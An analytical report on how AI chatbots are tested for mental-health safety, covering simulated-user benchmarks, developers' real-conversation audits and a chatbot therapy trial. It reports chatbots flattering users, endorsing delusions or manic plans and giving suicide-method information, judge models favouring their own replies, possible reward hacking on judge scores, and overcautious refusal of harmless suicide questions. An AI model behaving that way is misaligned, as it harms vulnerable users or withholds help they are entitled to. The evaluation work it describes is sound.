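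Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has slept three hours a night all week, has never felt sharper, and has planned a company that will make him rich. The chatbot praises his drive and offers to draw up a launch schedule. He takes this as a sign that his pace is sensible and stays up to follow the schedule. Losing sleep can worsen mania, so by the next evening he is more ill. He writes that he has resigned from his job and no longer needs to rest, which gives the chatbot a bolder plan to encourage. The same encouragement would not harm a well-rested person starting a business.

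The loop for psychosis resembles the one that Dohnány and colleagues proposed, and the two papers share researchers. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* gives an example of a concerning reply. The simulated user thinks the driver of a white van is watching him, perhaps because he is important, and the chatbot tells him that people often mistake awareness and intuition for paranoia.

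SIM-VAIL can capture only part of such a loop. It can show that the chatbot becomes more enthusiastic as the simulated user's plans become wilder. But a simulated user cannot lose sleep, so the worsening illness is an inference from what clinicians know about mania.

### What the nine chatbots did

Concerning behaviour was highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD. Chatbots did worst when users wanted them to glorify an extreme state or become a source of emotional support, and best when users wanted reassurance. Users with OCD generally got safe replies, but not when they asked for help making their rituals more efficient.

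The low scores for OCD may understate the harm. Reassuring someone about a handrail looks harmless, and one of the paper's reviewers noted that most people without training would do it. An overall rating of concern can easily miss this kind of harm, so the researchers also scored reassurance separately.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models did better than older ones, except for Grok. In at least 518 of the 810 conversations, the chatbot gave a reply that scored 7 or more for concern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only two of its 90 conversations. Every simulated user was trying to draw the chatbot into a bad reply, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use, as the University of Oxford points out in its summary.

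Concern tended to rise over the conversation, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The researchers identified four patterns: some conversations stayed safe, some got steadily worse, some went wrong after the first turn and stayed that way, and some went wrong and then recovered. A test of one message would have missed many of the conversations that got steadily worse.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also report trade-offs between risks, and suggest that reducing one kind of harm could increase another. The evidence for this is weaker than for their other findings. When they analyzed how the 13 scores varied together, the largest pattern, which accounted for 62% of the variation, was that most risks rose and fell together. The trade-off appears in a second pattern that accounted for 8.5%, with dependence and reassurance at one end and stigma and harm to others at the opposite end. A chatbot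 trained to keep its distance might well become colder, as happened when Pulipaka and colleagues used a prompt that put accuracy first. But SIM-VAIL compared existing chatbots and did not train any to reduce a risk, so it can't show that reducing one risk would increase another.

### Whether there is a loop

A reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* paper objected that rising concern doesn't prove there is a loop, because a chatbot might get steadily worse with anyone in crisis, whatever that person wrote. The researchers responded with two experiments on the conversations in which a reply had scored 7 or more, excluding the two conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

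In the first experiment, they rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply so that the user sounded less certain and more open to help, then had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning, so the chatbots were reacting to what the user wrote. In the second experiment, they kept the user's message and replaced the bad reply with a safer one. The chatbot's replies over the next turns scored about 0.7 points lower on the ten-point scale than in the original conversation, and the gap was still 0.4 points at the fifth turn.

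That is encouraging for developers, because catching one bad reply can improve what follows. The effect is modest, though, and could occur without any change in the user, because a chatbot's own earlier messages also shape its replies. The simulated users did press slightly less hard after the safer reply, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory, since they had instructed the simulated users to keep pressing. The experiments show that chatbots respond to pressure and to their own previous replies, but not that a real person's beliefs would change in the same way.

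### A test of suicide risk from a care provider

VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, but in more detail. Spring Health, a mental health care company with its own AI product, developed it. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which a language model plays 100 characters. Clinicians set the mix at 30% high risk, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% with no risk, as a control. Spring Health recommends two conversations per character, of up to 30 turns each.

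An LLM judge then assesses each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, held a supportive conversation, and respected the limits of AI. On each point, the judge answers a series of narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. The first failure it finds determines whether the rating is "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal", so developers can see which failure led to the rating. A chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge finds no failures.

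If a chatbot answered the one-in-the-morning message about the silent sister with sympathy and a helpline number but never asked about suicide, it would pass on noticing the risk and fail on asking about it. Failing to ask was by far the most common serious failure in the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The chatbots hardly ever overlooked the risk entirely, but in 53% of the clinicians' ratings on asking about risk, the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 3.7% of ratings on the limits of AI, the chatbot had given information about possible suicide methods.

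If the judge detects no sign of risk in a conversation, it marks the points as not relevant, which excludes the conversation from the main results. A hint of risk that both the chatbot and the judge missed would therefore not count against the chatbot.

### How closely the judge matches clinicians

The six Spring Health clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each, and their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.77. A GPT-4o judge reached 0.81 against their majority view. This comparison can make the judge look better than the clinicians, because individual clinicians' errors are often outvoted in a majority view. In a fairer comparison, adding the judge to the panel as another rater gave an agreement of 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. Three other judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored between 0.77 and 0.82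 against the majority view.

A judge can agree well with clinicians overall and still miss serious failures. The clinicians' majority rating was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases. Of the model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the fewest of these (82) and GPT-5.2 the most (90), so a developer who relied on any one judge would have missed between 15% and 23% of the failures that clinicians considered most serious. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, since in over a quarter of their disagreements, one saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm.

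All of these figures come from an earlier version of the test with ten characters, and from raters who worked for the company that made it. Belli and colleagues have since used the larger version on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, but no clinicians from outside the company appear to have checked it.

### When AI plays the patient, the chatbot and the judge

In both tests, one language model plays the patient, another responds and a third grades the responses. If all three have learned the same inaccurate pattern of how a manic person writes, the results could be consistent but wrong. One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers raised this objection to the first version, which relied on a single psychiatrist, the lead researcher, to check the grading model.

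In reply, the researchers recruited 27 doctors from the UK and US, who gave 491 ratings (488 in the published supplement). Each doctor saw one user message and one reply, without knowing which chatbot had written the reply or how the judge had scored it. They rated the simulated messages 4.14 out of 5 for realism on average. Their ratings of concern correlated at 0.49 with the judge's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The researchers conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

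This is a real improvement, but they interpret it too generously by treating the correlation of 0.41 between doctors as the limit of what a judge could achieve. A single doctor's rating is quite noisy, and if those errors are independent, a judge that perfectly matched the doctors' shared view would have a correlation with one doctor of about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. On the same assumption, 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.77 with the shared view, which is good but below the limit.

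Of the 27 doctors, 16 gave no specialty. The others were mostly general practitioners and general doctors, plus one anaesthetist, and none identified as a psychiatrist. The doctors also judged exchanges one at a time, although the paper's central claim is about harm that builds up over many turns. The lead researcher rated a third of the conversations in full, and his agreement with the judge was 0.73. This is better evidence on that point, though he helped design the test.

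Simulated users seem less realistic when clinicians read the whole conversation. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated the way these users communicated 2.89 out of 5 on average. Their ratings of how open the users were about suicide matched the intended level 36.5% of the time. Early versions of the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, whereas a real person in distress might write a few words and then stop replying.

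Models used as judges can also favour their own replies. In SIM-VAIL, four of the tested models also scored the conversations, and each gave its own replies lower concern scores than the other three did, by 0.9 points on average. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok 4 but only 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main judge for whole conversations, Claude Opus 4.5, was not one of the nine chatbots, and GPT-5.2 ranked the conversations in much the same way. However, the paper names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge of single turns in the doctors' study, and that model was also the simulated user and the chatbot with the best results. The 0.21-point gap is too small to explain its lead, but a repeat with a different model playing the user would be worthwhile.

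Rewording the judge's instructions barely changed the scores. This rules out the wording as a major source of error, but the judge could still be consistently wrong.

The test would have limits even with a perfect judge and a realistic user. The researchers reached the chatbots through the interface for software developers, so the models had no memory of the user and none of the extra instructions and filters found in consumer products. The consumer products might do worse because of memory, or better because of the filters. The ten-turn test conversations were also much shorter than those in the lawsuits, some of which ran for months. The researchers say their results establish a minimum level of risk. This is right in that the failures they found do happen, but the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

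### Results for newer models

In the largest test of this kind, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours in dozens of models, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Transluce made its simulated users more lifelike with anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic found in real conversations and shared with it. This is the best answer so far to the worry that simulated users are unrealistic, though it made Transluce partly dependent on companies whose models it was testing.

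The leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most still too readily helped with tasks such as writing a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. This is a hard problem because an innocent request can look the same, as in Torous's example of a goodbye letter to colleagues. Replies also increasingly mixed helpful and harmful content. A model might urge someone to seek support and then write the note anyway. Although the user still receives harmful material, this is progress, because older models were more likely to produce it without expressing any concern.

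In a smaller test, the company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tried them on six models, as Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports. Again, the models handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, according to GeekWire. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but wasn't always proactive enough.

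Most of the models in these tests are older than the ones people use at the end of 2026. Because models have improved between generations, SIM-VAIL's scores for GPT-4o or Grok 3 may not apply to current products. But tests have found that both older and newer models have difficulty with indirect signs of distress.

### Using a test to train a model

A developer could fairly easily use these tests for training. SIM-VAIL's second experiment produced a concerning reply and a safer one at the same point in each of several hundred conversations, and DPO trains on pairs like these. A developer could also use reinforcement learning, where the model talks with a simulated user for ten turns and the judge's score for the whole conversation is the reward. This would be affordable at a small scale, since Belli and colleagues estimate that running VERA-MH once on one company's model costs about $220.

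First, the developer would lose the test as an independent check. Belli and colleagues cite their version of Goodhart's law, that an evaluation stops being a good one when it becomes a target. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so a model can't memorise them, but its 100 characters are public and don't change. A model could learn how to respond to those characters, or to the way a particular language model plays a depressed person, without getting better with anyone else. The characters also mainly reflect people in the US and write only in English.

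Training on the judge's scores also invites reward hacking. If the judge gives credit for a direct question about suicide, the model may learn to ask it in every conversation, even with someone upset about a parking fine. VERA-MH marks down unnecessary safety questions, but only as suboptimal, so training on its ratings could still teach a model to ask too often. A judge that scores a reply well just for including a helpline number could similarly reward the mixed replies that Transluce found.

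Spring Health has already used VERA-MH to improve its mental health AI. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew, the company's chief product officer, says that the AI first scored 76 out of 100. The results showed that it could do more for people between detecting a risk and handing them over to a clinician. The company revised the AI's protocols to add more guidance for that interval, and the score rose to 82. The account does not indicate that the company trained the AI on the scores.

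The change sounds sensible and may well have helped people, but the second score is weaker evidence of safety than the first because the company had used the test to decide what to change. Mathew also uses the scores to argue that employers should prefer tools like Spring Health's to general-purpose chatbots. The company wrote the test, employed the clinicians who validated it and sells the product that scored higher. The single score also leaves out a lot, and Belli and colleagues report 20 numbers for each chatbot partly because they are wary of that problem.

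A developer could reduce this problem by keeping part of the test out of training. For example, it could train a model on SIM-VAIL's users with psychosis and mania and then test it on those with OCD and insecure attachment, with different models playing the user and the judge. If the model also improved with the new users, it would probably have learned something more general than how to score well with one judge. If it became less likely to encourage a manic plan but more likely to give excessive reassurance, that would be much better evidence of a trade-off than the patterns in SIM-VAIL's scores. Clinicians would still need to read some of the conversations without knowing which model wrote them, because a language model would be simulating even the held-back users.

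## What developers measured in real conversations

Developers have access to real conversations, which simulated tests only imitate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Slingshot AI have all published figures from their users' conversations, along with results from tests they designed or chose themselves.

### How OpenAI retrained ChatGPT

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and described the work later that month. The work began with detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, to the signs of a sensitive conversation and the replies it does and doesn't want. They covered severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot that displaces a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Outside experts reviewed the guides. OpenAI then trained the model further, changed parts of the product and measured the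 replies again.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model learned by imitating the ideal replies, by preference training on the ratings, or both, so another developer could copy only the broad steps of the process.

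Two of the published replies show what the training was for. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, says that no aircraft can do that, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. This validates the feeling without endorsing the belief, but at more than 300 words the reply is long for someone in a panic. In the other, a user says they prefer talking to AI. The model replies that it is meant to add to what people give, not replace it. But it also says "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud", which is close to the promise of constant availability that counsellors learn not to make.

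### Three measurements of the same change

OpenAI measured the result in real conversations and in automated tests of more than 1,000 hard conversations per area. It also had clinicians rate about 1,800 replies.

| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies, real traffic | Compliant replies on the automated test, August to October | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
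| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The automated results, converted to the same form as the others, show that non-compliant replies fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every area.

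Part of the gap may come from the different baselines, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measurements used the August version of GPT-5. Developers also used the taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance, and a reply could follow a taxonomy closely and still strike a psychiatrist as poor. The clinicians were an imperfect standard too, since they disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of replies.

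The jump from 27% to 92% is the least informative figure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that language models graded them. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.) Suppose two models each fail on 5% of messages, but on different ones. On a test made only from the first model's failures, the first model would score near zero and the second about 95%, although they are equally good. The retraining probably did improve ChatGPT, since all three measurements show improvement, but a test built this way exaggerates it.

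OpenAI also published only relative reductions for real traffic and for the clinicians' ratings. A 39% reduction could mean undesired replies fell from 10 in 100 to about 6, or from 50 in 100 to about 30. A service deciding whether to recommend ChatGPT would need to know the actual rates.

OpenAI attributes its real-traffic figure for suicide and self-harm to both the improved model and additional safeguards. Around the same time, the company expanded access to crisis hotlines and began moving some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The figure is therefore adequate for judging the product, but less useful for judging what training alone achieved.

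OpenAI also says its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in hard, long conversations, where it had admitted in August that safeguards could weaken. The retraining may have slightly reduced factual accuracy, which fell from 46% to 44% on a set of short questions. A difference that small could be chance, but a drop is consistent with the results of the warmth experiments.

### Why rare conversations are hard to count

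OpenAI estimated that, among users active in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues give for 2025, that is about 490,000 people in the first group and just over a million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added together.

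These are estimates of what people write, not diagnoses, and they depend heavily on the detector. Suppose 70 of every 100,000 users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and a developer can choose between two hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | Real cases found | False alarms | Share of users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: finds 90% of real cases, wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users | 63 | 100 | 0.16% |
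| Strict: finds 50% of real cases, wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other users | 35 | 10 | 0.045% |

The true share is 0.07% in both rows, but one detector flags more than twice that share and the other flags a third less. The sensitive detector is right about 99.9% of the people who show no signs, but there are so many of them that most of its flags are still wrong. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a rare disease. It accepts some false positives to find more real cases, but it hasn't published how many of its flags are correct or how many cases it misses.

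A developer could correct the estimate if it knew the detector's error rates. False alarms are fairly easy to measure, since clinicians can read a sample of what the detector flagged. Misses are much harder to measure because they are so rare among the users it didn't flag. In the first row, the detector misses seven of nearly 100,000 such users, so a clinician would have to read the conversations of about 14,000 users, on average, to find one miss.

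The detector's misses also affect the 65% reduction. The conversations it misses probably contain subtle signs, such as a remark about not bothering people any more, and the chatbot may well miss the same signs. If so, OpenAI measured its improvement mainly on the conversations that are easiest to recognise.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag leads to. An unnecessary helpline banner does little harm, but an unnecessary police visit could be frightening and dangerous. In an earlier post, OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. A social worker who learned that a client was at risk of self-harm might have a duty to tell someone.

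### What OpenAI's later system cards report

Rare events also make it hard to compare two versions of a model before release. If 100,000 people try each version for a week, about 70 in each group will show signs of psychosis or mania. If one version gives a bad reply to one in ten of them, the developer would be comparing seven bad replies with perhaps four from the other version, and the difference could easily be luck. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that such measurements have wide error bars. On hard tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance. In real use it seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result.

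By August 2026 OpenAI was also testing models with simulated users who adapt to each reply, and measuring the share of all replies that complied with its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that this share fell from 96.7% to 90.1% for self-harm when the company moved from its previous default model to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate of violations tripled. OpenAI still released the model, saying that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies and that it would keep investigating the discrepancy. Seeing no increase is weak reassurance, given how wide the error bars can be. However, the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better with them than the versions before June.

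The same card includes the first separate scores for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest on eating disorders, where it met the standard for teenagers in 80.8% of hard cases, up from 63.5% for the previous model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a problem that simulated tests had exposed in many models. Its tests on self-harm and violence include conversations in which the danger is clear only when the conversation is read as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains on these. It also tested the model with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This could help with harm that builds up over weeks, but it requires the company to keep track of some of the most sensitive things its users write.

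The card also reports whether the model refuses harmless requests, which matters because a chatbot could score well on safety by turning people away. The card warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable, since the tests, graders and policies keep changing. Better tests are welcome, but without a fixed one, outsiders can't easily tell how much ChatGPT has improved since October 2025.

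### Anthropic's tests on old conversations

In December 2025 Anthropic said it trains Claude by reinforcement learning, using people's preferences and examples based on the character it wants Claude to have, with advice from in-house experts. On Claude's website and app, a system prompt adds guidance on sensitive conversations, and a small separate model checks for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with local helplines when it finds them.

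Anthropic tested the models without the system prompt. The table shows how often three of them responded appropriately to messages about suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation over several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| A real conversation, continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

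The models score almost the same on the single-message test, while their scores differ by 30 points or more on the other two. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest concern score of the nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL, but it fell short of Anthropic's standard in about a fifth of longer conversations.

For the last test, Anthropic had the new models pick up partway through conversations that users had shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly, so the test shows whether a model can recover from a bad start. This is useful to know because a chatbot may already have spent an hour agreeing with a user's delusion. The test doesn't show how often the new models would make a bad start themselves.

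The models recovered much less often from sycophancy. On a similar test, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. All three had done very well on sycophancy in simulated conversations. Anthropic hadn't selected the real conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. It attributes the results to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. If Anthropic is right, its own results are evidence that warmth and candour conflict, and it chose warmth for Opus.

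Anthropic's 2026 system cards show that new models don't always improve on earlier ones. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports some regressions in replies about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic says it largely dealt with by updating the system prompt on its website. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5's replies could be too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results in September, and the system prompt again improved how the model handled harmful requests.

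Fixing a problem through the system prompt is quick, but it protects only people who use Anthropic's own product. A charity that builds a support chatbot on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it would get the regression without the fix. It would need to run its own tests each time it switched to a newer model.

Anthropic has also used real conversations to decide what to train. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, it kept about 639,000 from different users and looked for requests for personal guidance. After creating training data on relationship advice, it found half as much sycophancy in relationship conversations with Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6, and less on other subjects too.

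Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports an earlier Anthropic finding that people who discussed emotional issues with Claude tended to become more positive as the conversation went on. This finding is harder to interpret because either a good counsellor or a flatterer might have that effect, and exposure therapy often makes people feel worse at first.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

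Slingshot AI published a more detailed audit of Ash, its purpose-built model. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Ash on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, then fine-tuned it on experts' annotations. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-injury. The model itself is meant to recognise the risk and offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages. The classifier's fast first stage flags messages that might be relevant, and a slower language model reviews them. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and Ash's replies are monitored more closely for up to five turns.

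The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to research use. They ran an LLM judge on each conversation four times to check for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed.

| Step | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
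| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Risk confirmed, but no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The second layer matters because the model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations where the classifier missed a real risk. In one conversation, the user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for different levels of danger. When they later used only the code, the classifier missed it, but the model interpreted it correctly. Few people would think to include such a code in test messages, which is a good reason to read real ones.

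All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts. In the first, the user's only mention of self-injury was an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In the second, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user's urge to self-harm without offering resources, and the user left grateful feedback. Stamatis and colleagues regard these as edge cases rather than true failures. That seems fair for the third, where a clinician might well prefer the conversation to a helpline number. But the third case also shows that the audit measured whether Ash provided resources, not whether it handled the conversation well.

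The headline failure rate of 0.38% means that Ash failed in three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged, but many of those 800 contained no risk. Among the 80 conversations in which psychologists confirmed a risk, Ash failed in three, or 3.75%. That rate is too high because it leaves out the cases the classifier caught. If all 456 of those were real, the rate would be about 0.56%. The true rate among risky conversations that the judge could recognise is between 0.56% and 3.75%, probably nearer 0.56%.

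The overall failure rate could still be higher, because psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged, and the researchers accept that their figure is a lower bound. Even if psychologists had read 1,000 of the 19,200 unflagged conversations and found no failures, the true rate among all the unflagged conversations could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or nearly 60 conversations. The December result also isn't evidence that Ash improved, because the threshold for review had risen from one flag in four readings in September to three in December, so the psychologists saw fewer of the ambiguous cases.

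The audit also didn't cover delusions, mania or emotional reliance, or measure how often Ash offered crisis resources to people who didn't need them. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. The transcripts are private, for good reason, so nobody else can repeat the psychologists' reading of them.

### How Ash compared with general-purpose models

The researchers also ran four published safety tests on Ash, without its classifier, and on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the models scored close to 100% on two of the tests, which were too easy to show differences between them.

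A third test used prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. As judged by GPT-4o, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 20.3% for GPT-5, 52% for GPT-5.1 and 42.7% for GPT-5.2. When the tester offered a harmless-sounding reason for asking, Ash's rate of harmful replies on self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10%, close to GPT-5's 13%. The researchers gave the GPT models no system prompt, so the results don't show how ChatGPT performs with its safeguards.

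The remaining test measured how often a model directly answered 30 questions related to suicide, which clinicians had ranked by risk. Ash was far more cautious than the GPT models with high-risk questions, except at the very highest level, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were equally cautious. But Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash directly answered only 5.25% of the questions with very low risk, such as how many people die by suicide each year, while the GPT models answered all of them. Ash answered 26.6% of the next group, which includes a question from someone who wants to help a suicidal friend. The researchers describe Ash as adjusting better to risk, but these results look more like avoidance of the subject.

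Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends counting unnecessary refusals as failures alongside harmful replies, and by that standard Ash does poorly on this test. The study's abstract instead counts direct answers as harmful, even when they are harmless. It gives rates of "enabling or harmful content" for suicide and self-injury of 0.4% to 11.27% for Ash and 29% to 54.4% for general-purpose models, but the upper figure in each range is the share of all direct answers to the 30 questions. The two figures for general-purpose models also come from different models.

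Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures were much more common in the tests than in real use. That may be true, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the tests counted harmful content and the audit counted missing crisis resources.

### Who should check the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Slingshot AI each decided what counted as a good reply or a failure, measured their own products and chose what to publish. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that OpenAI's tests come with "vanishingly little detail" beyond category names such as "mental health". A psychiatrist would have little information with which to challenge OpenAI's definition of a good reply to someone with mania.

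Critics can also say that developers measure whatever has most recently embarrassed them. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* links the October update to the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents had filed in August. OpenAI was already working on suicide and self-harm, but it only added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests with that update. A late response can still be good, but the greater concern is harms that don't make headlines. None of OpenAI's three areas clearly covers a chatbot that reassures someone with OCD every night, and the mental health section in one of Anthropic's system cards from June 2026 has only two headings, one for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating.

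Outsiders have started to check what they can. Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that rates technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, with its memory on and off. The testers found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when they pushed back. The group still recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, because it can't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone on. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, so this isn't its intended use, but the verdict shows how a chatbot can handle crises well and still be a poor source of support. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how transparent and verifiable the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Neither the tests nor the comparison shows what happens in real conversations.

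With access to a random sample of real conversations, independent clinicians could read some that the detector had flagged and many more that it had not, then publish the detector's error rates. They could grade the replies by their own standard as well as the developer's, and report the share of bad replies before and after a change, not only the percentage fall. An outside body could also keep a secret set of test conversations and run it on every new model to compare them over time.

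Anthropic's $5 million grant programme for independent research on wellbeing, announced alongside its guidance, could fund some of this work. Developer funding is less of a problem if the researchers choose the questions and can publish unwelcome results.

Privacy is the main obstacle to studying real conversations. Someone who told ChatGPT about a suicide plan didn't agree to let a stranger read it. Slingshot AI used only conversations from people who had opted in, which is more respectful, but those people may differ from the ones who declined. Researchers could also work inside the company's systems, with names and places removed beforehand, and take away only totals. They would still see only the conversations, so they would have to ask people whether they called the helpline or were any better a month later.

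## Clinical trials and what regulators ask for

To find out whether a chatbot helps users recover, researchers need to measure their symptoms before and after they use it, and compare the change with that in similar people who didn't use it. A randomised trial makes the groups similar by assigning people to them by chance. In March 2025, Heinz and colleagues published the first such trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, in *NEJM AI*.

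### The Therabot trial

A team at Dartmouth College began developing Therabot in 2019. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, the researchers built a training set from evidence-based practice in psychotherapy and CBT, with psychologists and psychiatrists advising throughout. The work took more than 100,000 hours, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, and the team fine-tuned a language model on the resulting dialogues. If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. More than 90% of an earlier version's replies had matched good therapeutic practice, which gave the team confidence to run a trial.

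The Therabot trial recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The trial randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four. Only seven people withdrew.

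| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, average fall with Therabot | 6.13 points | 7.93 points |
| Depression, average fall on the waiting list | 2.63 points | 4.22 points |
| Anxiety, Therabot's advantage (d) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Weight concerns, Therabot's advantage (d) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Scores on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire, range from 0 to 27. The other two rows use Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. The estimates are imprecise. For weight concerns after eight weeks, the plausible range is from 0.07, which is almost no effect, to 1.18.

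Dartmouth reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people who used its Therabot chatbot. People on the waiting list, who had no chatbot, improved more than half as much. The trial's evidence for Therabot is therefore the difference between the groups, which was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. That is still a worthwhile effect. The researchers treat a fall of five points as clinically meaningful for a patient, but other research puts the threshold nearer three.

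On average, people used Therabot for about six hours and sent 260 messages. They rated their working alliance with it at 3.59 on a standard questionnaire, similar to the scores of patients in outpatient psychotherapy, according to the researchers' own centre at Dartmouth, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. The psychotherapy scores came from a different sample, so the trial can't show that the same people would bond equally strongly with Therabot and a therapist. The rating is also ambiguous. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, said the team hadn't expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend", and use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. People may have been getting support when they needed it, or they may have been starting to rely on Therabot emotionally, which was not among the trial's main outcomes.

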